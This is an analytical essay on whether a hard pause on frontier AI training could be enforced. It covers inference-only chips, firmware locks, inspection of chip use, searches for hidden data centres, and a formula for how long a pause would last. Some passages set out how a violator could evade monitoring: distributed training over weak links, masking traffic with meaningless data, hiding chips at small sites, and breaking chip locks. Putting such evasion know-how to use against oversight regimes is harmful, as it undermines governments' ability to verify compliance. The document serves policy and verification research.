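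Training methods that communicate less make the problem worse. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, in which each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. Their small test models performed about as well as models trained with constant communication, but the groups exchanged 500 times less data. If the developer in the example combined results every 100 steps, the run would take about three months under the strictest limit above, instead of four years. However, copies that train separately for longer drift further apart, which can make the combined model worse, and this loss in quality tends to grow with the number of groups.

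Developers have since used related methods on much larger models. In March 2026 a project called Covenant reported training a 72-billion-weight model over the ordinary internet, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took roughly 1/250 of the computation in the illustrative frontier run. Each participant contributed a server of powerful Nvidia chips with fast links between them. Covenant shows that weak links between sites are no longer a reliable barrier to training, but it is much weaker evidence about chips that have slow links to all their neighbours.

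Methods like DiLoCo let developers train on lower-quality hardware, but they take as much computation as before or slightly more. They therefore don't improve training efficiency, which Eichengreen and colleagues name as a factor affecting the length of a pause. Anyone planning a pause that relied on slow links would have to count these methods as a separate threat, and *The Closing Window* accordingly lists distributed training among the kinds of research its regime would restrict.

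Limiting the memory on each chip achieves less than the 16-to-1 ratio suggests, because chips pool their memory. The 16 terabytes in the example would fit on 56 of Nvidia's B300 chips. If a rule allowed only 16 gigabytes per chip, each copy of the model would need 1,000 chips, and a developer with 100,000 chips could still train 100 copies at once. The main effect would be to force more traffic through the links between chips, so a memory limit is useful mainly with a link limit.

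Some commercial inference chips have very little memory. Groq, a chip company, made one with only 230 megabytes, all of it on the processor, where the chip can read it extremely fast. Storing the trillion-weight model at 8 bits would take over 4,000 of these chips, and training it in the usual way would take about 70,000. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology, reportedly for $20 billion, so the largest maker of training chips evidently expects demand for a separate inference product. However, Groq's chips can load any model, and nothing in their design prevents an owner from changing the weights.

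### Removing the arithmetic for training

Google's first AI chip, from 2015, could only do inference. It multiplied 8-bit whole numbers, which were precise enough to run a model but not to train one by the methods of the time. Google added training in the next version two years later.

Training needs precise arithmetic because each correction to a model's weights is tiny. In one common 8-bit format, the next number above 1 is 1.125. If a weight is 1 and the correction is 0.0001, the result rounds back to 1 and the correction is lost. A rule could therefore ban factories from putting more precise arithmetic on inference chips. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include limits on precision or on the rate of arithmetic.

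This barrier has been weakening for years. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic. In September 2025 Nvidia researchers reported training a 12-billion-weight model on ten trillion tokens, mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with results close to those of an 8-bit run. Both teams kept higher precision for the sensitive parts of the calculation, including the weights' master copies, but those parts are a small share of the arithmetic, and other processors could do some of them. Inference is also moving to 4 bits, so a limit that allowed modern inference would now also allow most of the arithmetic in a modern training run.

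Removing the circuits for the backward calculation would have a similar weakness. Wᵀe and e xᵀ are matrix multiplications like W x, and a flexible chip can do them if its software rearranges the numbers. Researchers have also fine-tuned models (trained finished models further) without any backward calculation, by making small random changes to the weights and keeping those that help. This works for some fine-tuning but is very inefficient for training a large model from scratch.

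A simpler approach is to limit a chip's total arithmetic speed. When a model writes an answer one token at a time, memory speed usually matters more than arithmetic speed, but in training arithmetic speed usually matters more. Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China after the 2023 export controls, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and slightly faster memory. It is therefore good for inference but poor for training, which would cost roughly seven times as much as on H100s if the two chips were the same price. Even so, China's Tencent reportedly trained a large model on H20s. A sevenfold increase in cost might slow a competitor down, but it is far too small for a ten-year pause.

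### Locks in the firmware

A manufacturer could leave a chip's abilities intact but restrict what it can load. The chip's firmware, its most basic built-in software, would load only programs and weights that carry an authority's digital signature. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a related scheme, in which a chip stops working unless its licence is regularly renewed. Phones and game consoles already use signature checks, and many AI chips use them to protect their own firmware.

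A lock barely slows a chip, and the authority could approve a safer version of a model without requiring new chips. But the penalty disappears if someone breaks the lock. Nvidia's experience with gaming cards is discouraging. In February 2021 it released a card with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit, and in May 2022 a mining company released software that defeated it on most of the affected cards. Designers could make a better lock for AI chips, perhaps a much better one, but it would have to withstand governments, which have more money than miners and can take chips apart in a laboratory.

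If inspectors don't trust the locks, they have to monitor what the chips do. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) includes, as one option for American regulation, a rule that companies use all their computing for inference. Such a rule could start with chips that companies already own, but someone would have to enforce it for as long as it lasted.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that verifying how chips are used would reliably slow training substantially only if inspectors could do at least one of four difficult things. They could make the chips prove what more than 95% of their computation was for, provably fill the chips' memory, wipe that memory every few minutes so that a secret training run kept losing its progress, or rerun the chips' outputs so exactly that less than 0.01% of the capacity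 for hidden messages remained. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Making new chips physically unable to train would spare inspectors this work for those chips.

### Inspecting the factory's output

Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections of chip factories. A hard pause would require these inspections, and how well they worked would depend on the feature that made a chip inference-only.

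Hardwired chips would be the easiest to inspect. A factory prints each layer of a chip from a plate called a mask, and for these chips the model's weights are part of the pattern. The approving authority could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved pattern and check the factory's mask file against it. Inspectors could pick finished chips at random and give them test questions. Since the model is fixed, they would know in advance exactly what a genuine chip should answer. They could also grind down a few chips and photograph the wiring.

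If approved chips worked without HBM, as the HC1 does, memory accounting would also be simpler. Memory makers would have almost no legitimate reason to ship HBM to AI chip factories, so any large delivery would be suspicious.

Inspectors could also check link and memory limits on the finished product, because fast connections take up a lot of space at a chip's edge and need visible contacts on its package. They should insist that forbidden circuits be absent, not just switched off. Chipmakers often sell partly faulty chips with the bad sections disabled, and those sections sometimes still work. In 2009, many buyers of a three-core AMD processor found they could turn its fourth core back on. A firmware lock would be the hardest feature to inspect, because locked and unlocked chips can have the same circuits.

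The rule would also have to cover chips that aren't sold for AI, such as consumer graphics cards. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these cards out of their analysis and say further research is needed on whether they could be used to break an agreement. Nvidia's best gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory and does arithmetic quickly, and 500 of them could hold the 16 terabytes in the example. The slow links between cards would make a frontier training run very inefficient, but methods like DiLoCo reduce that disadvantage too. Governments could require gaming cards to have less memory or slower arithmetic, but they would then be regulating a product that millions of people buy.

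### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning

The arithmetic so far covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Frontier developers now also use a lot of computing for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

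Making the attempts is inference, and a model may make many attempts at each problem, each thousands of tokens long, before its weights change. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model this way, using volunteers' computers around the world to make the attempts. The attempts used about four times as much computing as changing the weights did. At that ratio, a developer with enough inference chips would need training chips for only a fifth of the computing.

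A flexible inference chip, such as Groq's, could therefore contribute to training without doing a backward calculation. It would make the attempts, and a smaller group of old training chips would calculate the corrections and send back new weights. A signature check could prevent this if it reliably limited the chip to approved weights, because each round of training needs attempts from a version of the model close to the latest one.

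Hardwired chips would block most reinforcement learning, since they would keep making attempts with the original model instead of the updated one. But a hardwired chip with rewritable adapters could make attempts for a model that was still improving. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines reported in September 2025 that, in their reinforcement-learning experiments, training even very small adapters worked as well as changing all the weights. That is a reason to leave out the rewritable memory, although customers could then not adapt models to their own work.

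Fine-tuning raises a related difficulty, because it can add a lot of capability with little computation. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a model far better at mathematics and programming, mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports that the additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for V3. A developer who already has a frontier model can therefore improve it with a small fraction of the chips needed to create it.

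Eichengreen and colleagues' rule is about chips for training "new frontier models", and it isn't obvious whether R1 would count as a new model or as a better version of V3. The distinction hardly matters for hardwired chips, because R1 would need its own chips and therefore its own approval. But R1 could still run on the training chips that companies already have. The rule can keep an unapproved improvement off new chips, but only controls on existing chips can prevent companies from making the improvement.

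### Running an approved model for longer

A model can also perform better without any change to its weights. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, works through a problem step by step before it answers. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how o1's performance improved when OpenAI gave it more time, and so more computing power, to think. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that American export controls were limiting China's access to chips on the belief that pretraining was the main driver of progress, while inference was becoming central to advancing AI capabilities.

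A hard pause is open to the same criticism, since it would let factories make unlimited numbers of fast inference chips. But gaining capability by using more computing to run a model takes very large increases in computing. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing. That is about five percentage points for each tenfold increase. These figures can't be applied directly to other tasks, because they come from a single test with a maximum score of 100%, but diminishing gains like these are typical of this approach.

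If hardwired chips cut the cost of inference by a factor of ten, every user could afford ten times as much computing, and a government or large company could run far more copies of an approved model at once. Some of those copies could work on AI research. Eichengreen and colleagues' rule allows gains of this kind because it permits approved models to run quickly. To know what it was approving, an authority would have to test each model with much more computing than ordinary customers buy today, and allow for what they might be able to buy ten years later.

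## What would happen to the training chips that already exist?

Even if chip production stopped, companies and governments could keep training new frontier models on the roughly 20 million AI chips they already own. If all these chips could share the work perfectly, they would finish the trillion-weight training run in the first section's example in about four hours.

Eichengreen and colleagues describe the hard pause as a halt in production, and Krueger adds a plan to replace existing chips with inference-only ones. According to Krueger, the team's analysis suggests that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of the chips that exist today. "Govern" could mean anything from monitoring a chip to scrapping it, all of which would require finding it first.

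### Who has the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Most of those belong to a few American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Of the rest, China has 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners have 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of that 3.36 million too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

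It is harder to find out which buildings hold the chips than who owns them. The data centres Epoch has identified hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones and used only public information. Its *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing power in its sample was in the United States and 15% was in China, but the sample covered a small part of the world's total.

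Chips also move. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. That is more than half of Epoch's total figure for China. The Chinese government had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. Because some Chinese companies rent computing power, even a register of chip owners and addresses would not show who was using which chips.

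### How quickly they wear out

If governments waited for the existing chips to fail, they would have to wait a long time. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had permanently disabled a chip, only about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate.

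chips left after t years = chips today × (1 − annual failure rate)ᵗ

If 9% of the chips failed each year, nearly 8 million of the 20.2 million would still work after ten years, compared with about 15 million if 3% failed each year. The true rate is probably below 9%, because technicians can often revive a faulty chip by restarting or repairing it. The rate may rise as the chips age, but the owner of a secret site could run them gently and keep spares.

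Most companies retire chips that still function, because newer ones do the same work with less electricity. They typically write off servers over five or six years. During a pause nobody could buy a better training chip, so anyone who still wanted to train would keep their old ones. Google said in 2025 that it was still running seven- and eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity.

Fast inference-only chips could also make the old chips uncompetitive for serving customers. The owners would then want to sell them, and the most eager buyers might be people who want to train models. A government that relied on the old chips wearing out would therefore still have to control the second-hand market.

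### Monitor, convert or scrap

Converting an old chip to inference-only use is difficult because the circuits that run a model also perform most of the computation in training. Inspectors could install locked firmware or remove the network equipment that connects servers. A single server with eight H100s would still have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to run many models, but training the trillion-weight model in the example would take at least 25 such servers. An owner could reconnect the servers, so inspectors would have to keep returning.

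Shredded chips would need no further inspection, but existing AI services would shrink until new chips arrived. The Institute for Progress estimates that 6.89 million chips will be produced in 2026. At that rate, factories would take roughly three years to make as many chips as now exist. They would match the computing power sooner, because the new chips would be faster than most of the old ones.

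As an illustration, companies could hand in their old chips for destruction and receive new inference-only chips in return. Services would keep running, and the number of chips to guard would fall every month. Krueger points out that inference-only chips could not be used to advance the frontier even if they were stolen or smuggled abroad. The old chips would remain dangerous wherever they went, so governments would have to track their location and use until the swap was complete.

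### Counting chips from records

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the proposed mechanisms into those that track new chips, those that prevent the misuse of known chips, and those that find hidden ones. They expect governments could do the first two today if they fully applied the available measures. Finding hidden chips also mostly works today for large sites, but they expect it to be the first part of an agreement to fail.

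The search would begin with paperwork. Chipmakers, packaging plants and server companies keep records of what they made and where they shipped it, and inspectors could use these to draw up a balance:

missing chips = chips made − chips found at declared sites − chips proved destroyed

This method can reveal that a chip is missing even if it is in a warehouse like the ones in Hong Kong, where it uses no power and gives off no heat. It doesn't show where the chip went. Its accuracy also depends on the records, and a 1% error in a total of 20.2 million is 202,000 chips, more than enough to train a frontier model. The records would expose companies' customers and prices, and some governments' secret purchases. Most of the information already exists, though it is scattered among many companies in several countries. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register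 of chip locations.

The main weakness is false paperwork, like that behind Huawei's two million TSMC dies. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) describes how the United States has begun to make factories check customers' claims. A factory can no longer assume that a chip performs as the customer's specifications state, and designers have to prove that their chips comply. TSMC reportedly stopped some shipments to Chinese designers as a result, and the rule threatened supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A government can evidently impose checks at the factory at short notice, though at the risk of disrupting ordinary trade. But inspectors would have to use old invoices to trace chips that left the factory years ago.

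### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors would next visit the declared sites and compare the chips there with the register. They would not have to test every chip. If they choose chips at random,

chance of catching a cheat = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)ⁿ

where n is the number of chips tested. Suppose an owner has secretly removed 1% of the 100,000 chips at a site and put dummies in their place. An inspector who tests 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Spreading the theft over many sites doesn't help the owner much, because inspectors would be taking samples at all of them.

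An inspector also needs to know that a chip is genuine. Recent Nvidia chips each contain a unique secret key, which they can use to sign a random message from the inspector. A fake chip could forward the message to a real one elsewhere, but the reply would take longer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the real chip is less than 100 kilometres away. In late 2025 Nvidia developed software that uses similar delays to estimate which country a chip is in, and offered it to customers as an option. Many older chips lack a suitable key, so inspectors would have to examine them by hand.

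Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, whom governments could send as soon as they agreed to. Visits would reveal a data centre's size and layout, which matters most for military sites, but inspectors could count chips without seeing any model or customer data. The number of sites is a bigger difficulty. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres with more than 0.1 megawatts of power, enough for about 100 H100s. They therefore assume that governments would gather the chips into a smaller number of monitored buildings. Of the eight proposals, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes this step.

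The same draft treaty would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which is two servers. A limit this low leaves little room for cheating at declared sites, but it would subject universities and small companies to inspection as well as the large AI developers.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Once the chips are in monitored buildings, inspectors must check that nobody trains a forbidden model on them. The least intrusive form of this chip-use verification measures network traffic and power use from outside the chip. In ordinary training, thousands of chips send each other gigabytes of corrections to the model at the same moment, every few seconds, and their power use rises and falls in step. Inference produces smaller and less regular flows. A device on the network cables could detect the difference without reading the data.

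These measurements of power and traffic expose few secrets and would catch a careless cheat, but a careful one could use a method like DiLoCo, which combines corrections far less often, or send meaningless traffic to obscure the pattern. Engineers know how to take the measurements, but they have much less experience doing so when a government is trying to fool them.

Rerunning the work is a stronger test. The operator would keep a log of every job and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the log, so that they could detect any later changes. Inspectors would pick jobs at random, repeat them on chips they trusted, and compare the results. If an operator had spent half of a chip's time on secret training, it would have to fill the gap in the log with invented results, and some of these would fail the comparison.

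Rerunning jobs could also catch a developer who used the chips for the trial-and-error stage of training. That stage looks like inference, but the attempts have to come from a model whose weights keep changing, so the inspectors' copy of the approved model would give different answers. But inspectors would need the model's weights and its users' conversations to repeat a job. A company would be very unlikely to give these to a foreign government, so the reruns would have to take place in a sealed facility that both sides trusted. Rounding differences between chips also make results vary slightly even when a developer follows the rules, so some cheating could go undetected.

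The chips could do some of the checking, by keeping signed records of their work or running only with a licence. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), a paper on controls inside the chip, reports that recent feasibility surveys found the enforcement mechanisms in particular to be largely policy proposals, without designs that engineers could build. Most existing chips could gain such mechanisms only through new firmware.

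*The Closing Window* warns that verification could fail even if nobody managed to cheat, because suspicion alone might destroy confidence in it. Governments could respond by showing each other everything their chips ran. As a last resort, they could switch off the chips and let inspectors from a rival country confirm that the power was off.

Switching chips off is a crude but effective way to stop training. Koopmanschap and Barten rate the control of known chips as achievable today largely because, when the chips are all in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. Their rating therefore depends much less on the unfinished verification technology than it might seem. But it is only about stopping training, and cutting the power also prevents owners from running approved models on their chips. *The Closing Window* describes this loss as serious.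 A hard pause would reduce it over time, because new inference-only chips could run those models instead.

### Finding undeclared sites

None of this would detect an undeclared data centre. But a secret site has to get rid of its heat, and larger sites have more conspicuous cooling equipment. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's description of sites of different sizes, with size measured as the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The last column uses the first section's assumptions about chip speed and the size of a training run.

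| Size in H100s | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to train the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large data centre with extensive cooling | 35 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers on a fairly small building | 11 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 9.5 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 95 years |

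Satellites can find most sites of 10 megawatts or more if nobody has tried to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed the four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site stands out because its chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. One test with so few small sites is weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. But satellites are available now, don't need permission from the country being observed, and don't reveal anything about anyone's models.

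Electricity records can also help locate data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some using as much as 500 megawatts. An inspector with the grid's records could draw up a list of buildings to visit, but would also learn a good deal about the country's industry. The method fails if the government controls the electricity company and falsifies the records, or if the site has its own generator.

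Purchases and staff may reveal more about a secret site. Somebody has to buy the transformers, chillers and network equipment, and the engineers who run the site could talk about it. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers. Intelligence agencies already look for this kind of evidence, but a government that learned of a site from a spy might not be able to prove its case without exposing the spy.

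All of these methods work less well if owners deliberately hide their chips, for example underground or in a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think a site at the upper end would be hard to hide.

### How large a secret site would need to be

The table's example model is smaller than today's frontier models. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, but Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations per second performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year.

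chips needed = training operations ÷ operations per chip per year

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.26 × 10²² ≈ 40,000 chips

The site would use 40 megawatts, at about one kilowatt per chip including the rest of the server. With B300s, which are about two and a half times as fast, it would need about 16,000 chips and 30 megawatts. The strongest models of late 2026 probably took several times as much computation as Grok 4. If they took ten times as much, a secret site would need 400,000 H100s and 400 megawatts to train one in a year. Satellites can find sites much smaller than any of these if nobody hides them.

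If governments found 99.9% of the world's chips, Krueger's figure, about 20,000 would still be missing. If each was as fast as an H100, a single secret programme that had them all could train a model like Grok 4 in two years. If governments found only 99%, the missing chips could do it in ten weeks, and the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten think might stay unaccounted for could do it in two weeks. In practice the missing chips would have many owners, and some would be broken or forgotten in storerooms. Still, investigators would have to learn far more than public records show today, and finding 99% instead of 99.9% would leave ten times as many chips missing.

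The search would also have to be more thorough in the country with more chips. To fill a 40,000-chip site, China would need to hide about 3.6% of the chips that Epoch attributes to it, while American companies would need to hide only about 0.3% of theirs. Chinese inspectors might therefore reasonably ask for tighter checks in the United States than American inspectors would need in China.

A secret programme might do better to divide its chips among 40 one-megawatt sites, which satellites would probably miss, and connect them over the internet with a method like DiLoCo. But it would then have to keep all 40 sites hidden. If each site had a 95% chance of going undetected for a year, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 would go undetected is about 13%.

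The size of the secret site also depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with firm limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A cheat would need about 80,000 H100s to break the highest limit within a year, but 80 would be enough to break the lowest, and they would fit in a shipping container. A stricter limit gives more protection against dangerous models but is much harder for inspectors to enforce.

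### Detection before breakout

Secret sites become harder to find over time, because they need fewer chips as training methods improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed to train a given model halved every year. The site of 40,000 chips would need only 10,000 after two years, which is about the smallest site that satellites reliably find. After five years it would need 1,250 chips, and its chillers would look like a hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection becomes intractable as the required site shrinks, and that an agreement would then cover only the chips its members chose to show.

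Supporters of a pause can reply that inspectors don't have to find a secret site at once, as long as they find it before it finishes its work. *AI breakout time* borrows this idea from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Breakout time there meant the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb, and the agreement aimed to lengthen it from a few months to at least a year by limiting Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium. For AI, it is the time a party that breaks the pause would need to train a model beyond the permitted level. Detection is early enough if

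time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

A thorough search at the start lengthens breakout time. A programme that hid 40,000 H100s could train a model like Grok 4 in a year, while one that hid only 4,000 would need ten years with today's methods. Over ten years, inspectors would have many chances to notice unusual purchases or hear from a whistleblower.

According to the post, the Iran agreement collapsed for political reasons that had little to do with this part of its design. That is a fair reading, since international inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied when the United States withdrew in 2018. But uranium is easier to control than computation, because the amount needed for a bomb stays much the same from year to year. Under the halving assumption, a training run started three years into the pause would take the programme with 4,000 chips only about 15 months.

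The reply is therefore convincing for the early years, when a useful secret site would be large and slow. Later it would depend increasingly on informants and on how few chips had escaped the first search. It also holds only if governments would act on a discovery within the months that remained, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze the response to a violation.

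## How long could a pause last?

A pause on frontier training lasts until someone can train a forbidden model on hidden chips, which becomes easier every year as training methods improve. Eichengreen and colleagues estimate that a well-implemented pause could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training efficiency improves, among other factors. Their estimate is not a forecast of how well governments would implement a pause.

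A simple model shows what ten years would require. It is an illustration and not the team's own calculation.

### The margin and the rate

The model needs two numbers. One is the violator's shortfall at the start of the pause:

M = computation needed to pass the permitted level with today's methods ÷ computation a violator can assemble

The other, g, is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. If g is 2, the computation needed to train a given model halves every year. After t years the violator needs gᵗ times less computation than at the start, and the pause fails when gᵗ reaches M. The pause therefore lasts about

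T = ln M ÷ ln g

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If M is 1,000, the pause lasts 10 years at g = 2 but only 6.3 years at g = 3. Turned round, a ten-year pause needs a margin of g¹⁰, which is 1,024 at g = 2 and 59,049 at g = 3.

Better inspection adds time slowly because of the logarithms. If inspectors find half of the chips that a secret programme has hidden, M doubles, which extends the pause by one year at g = 2 and by less than eight months at g = 3. A modest rise in g can cancel the time gained from several such doublings.

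Chips also wear out, which helps the inspectors. If a violator loses a share w of its chips each year and can't replace them, the formula becomes

T = ln M ÷ ln(g × (1 − w))

With M = 1,000 and g = 2, the pause would last about 14.7 years instead of 10 if a violator lost 20% of its chips each year. But 20% is probably too high. At 9%, the rate Meta's training faults would imply if every fault were permanent, the pause would last 11.5 years, and at 3% it would last 10.4. If smuggling or secret production instead increased the violator's stock by 20% a year, the pause would last 7.9 years.

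### How large could the margin be?

The value of M depends on how much computation today's frontier models took and how many chips a violator could hide. Suppose again that the strongest models of late 2026 took ten times the computation of Grok 4. Training one in a year would then take 400,000 H100s. A year is a reasonable period because *AI breakout time* follows the Iran nuclear agreement's one-year margin. M is then 400,000 divided by the number of H100s in the largest secret programme.

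On these assumptions, a margin of 1,000 means that no secret programme has more than 400 H100s, or fifty servers. At g = 3, a ten-year pause would require that no secret programme has more than seven chips, which is less than one server.

If governments found 99.9% of existing chips, Krueger's figure, about 20,000 would still be missing. In the worst case, one programme would have all of them, M would be 20, and the pause would last 4.3 years at g = 2 or 2.7 years at g = 3. If the largest programme had only 1,000 chips, which would fit in a one-megawatt site that satellites would probably miss, M would be 400, and the pause would last 8.6 years at g = 2, or 10 years if 9% of the chips also failed each year. Krueger's percentage and the ten-year estimate are therefore compatible only if the missing chips are thinly spread or training methods improve slowly.

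The margin also depends on the least computation a violator would need to exceed the permitted level, which may be less than training a model from scratch requires. A violator could steal the weights of an existing model, or download an open one, and improve them through post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used only about 5% as much computation to turn its V3 model into R1 as it had used to train V3. If 5% were also enough for a violator to pass the frontier, M would be 20 times smaller, and at g = 2 the pause would be 4.3 years shorter.

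Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently. That system could then most likely build more capable ones. The 5% figure may be out of date, though, because developers now spend much more on reinforcement learning. If computation were split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as it was for Grok 4, starting from an existing model would halve the computation needed and shorten the pause by only one year at g = 2.

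### Measured rates of improvement

Researchers have measured g in several ways, and the results differ by more than a factor of ten.

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition model, with 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed. The computation required had halved every 16 months, so g was about 1.7.

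In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI published the best-known estimate for language models. They collected more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023, all on the same two collections of text. They fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of text it trained on and the year. If newer models did better than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text, they attributed the difference to better methods. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8.

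That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months (g = 5.3 to 1.8). With a margin of 1,000, the pause could last from 4.2 to 11.6 years. Guaranteeing ten years would require a margin of 380 at the slow end of the interval and 17 million at the fast end.

Comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek's V3 gives a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. V3 came out 21 months later and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A sixfold reduction in 21 months makes g about 2.8. V3 also did better on most tests, so the reduction for equal performance was larger, but two models are a very small sample.

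More recent estimates tend to be higher. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the rate was about 4. *The Closing Window* cites estimates ranging from 3 to 60. The highest comes from Aaron Scher, whose December 2025 analysis compared the training computation of released models with similar general capability. This method includes gains from post-training, which measuring a model's error on ordinary text misses. At g = 60, a margin of 1,000 would last only 20 months.

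A rate of 60 is probably too high for this purpose. Comparisons of released models measure how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first. A developer who is behind can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Approved models would still be available during a pause, so someone breaking it could use distillation to get close to the permitted level. But the pause fails only when someone goes past that level, and they would have no stronger model to learn from at that point. Still, even at g = 10 a margin of 1,000 lasts just three years, so ten years would be realistic only if the high estimates were far too high.

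### Gains that need large scale

The best evidence for a low g comes from a November 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, which tried to account for the roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small language models with and without each of the period's main inventions and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, these inventions accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than 100-fold.

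Much of the rest depended on scale. The largest advance was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it saves little on a small run and a great deal on a large one. After allowing for this effect of scale, the researchers could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold at the frontier.

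A secret programme has fewer chips than a frontier developer, so it would benefit less from advances of this kind. A 100-fold gain over eleven years makes g only about 1.5 a year. At that rate, a margin of 1,000 would last more than 16 years, and even a single programme with 20,000 hidden chips would take seven years to become dangerous.

However, the experiments used models far smaller than those a serious violator would train. A programme with 400 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, more than DeepSeek used for V3. At that scale the transformer's advantage is already very large. The right value of g for such a programme is probably below the frontier rate, but much closer to it than to 1.5.

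The table applies the formula to the main estimates, without allowing for chip wear.

| Estimate | g | Length of pause if M = 1,000 | Margin needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small-scale gains, 2012–2023 | At most 1.5 | At least 16.5 years | At most 66 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 13.3 years | 180 |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) | 6.6 years (11.6 to 4.2) | 33,000 (380 to 17 million) |
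| Highest estimate in *The Closing Window* | 60 | 1.7 years | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

### OpenAI's loss record

All of these measurements predate 2026, when progress in pretraining appears to have sped up. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

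*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own computer code. The paper, written for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

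A fall in loss can't simply be converted into a value of g, so training efficiency may not have accelerated by the same factor. It would be alarming if it had. The computation needed would halve every seven or eight weeks instead of every year, and the margin of 1,000 that lasts ten years at g = 2 would be gone in 17 months.

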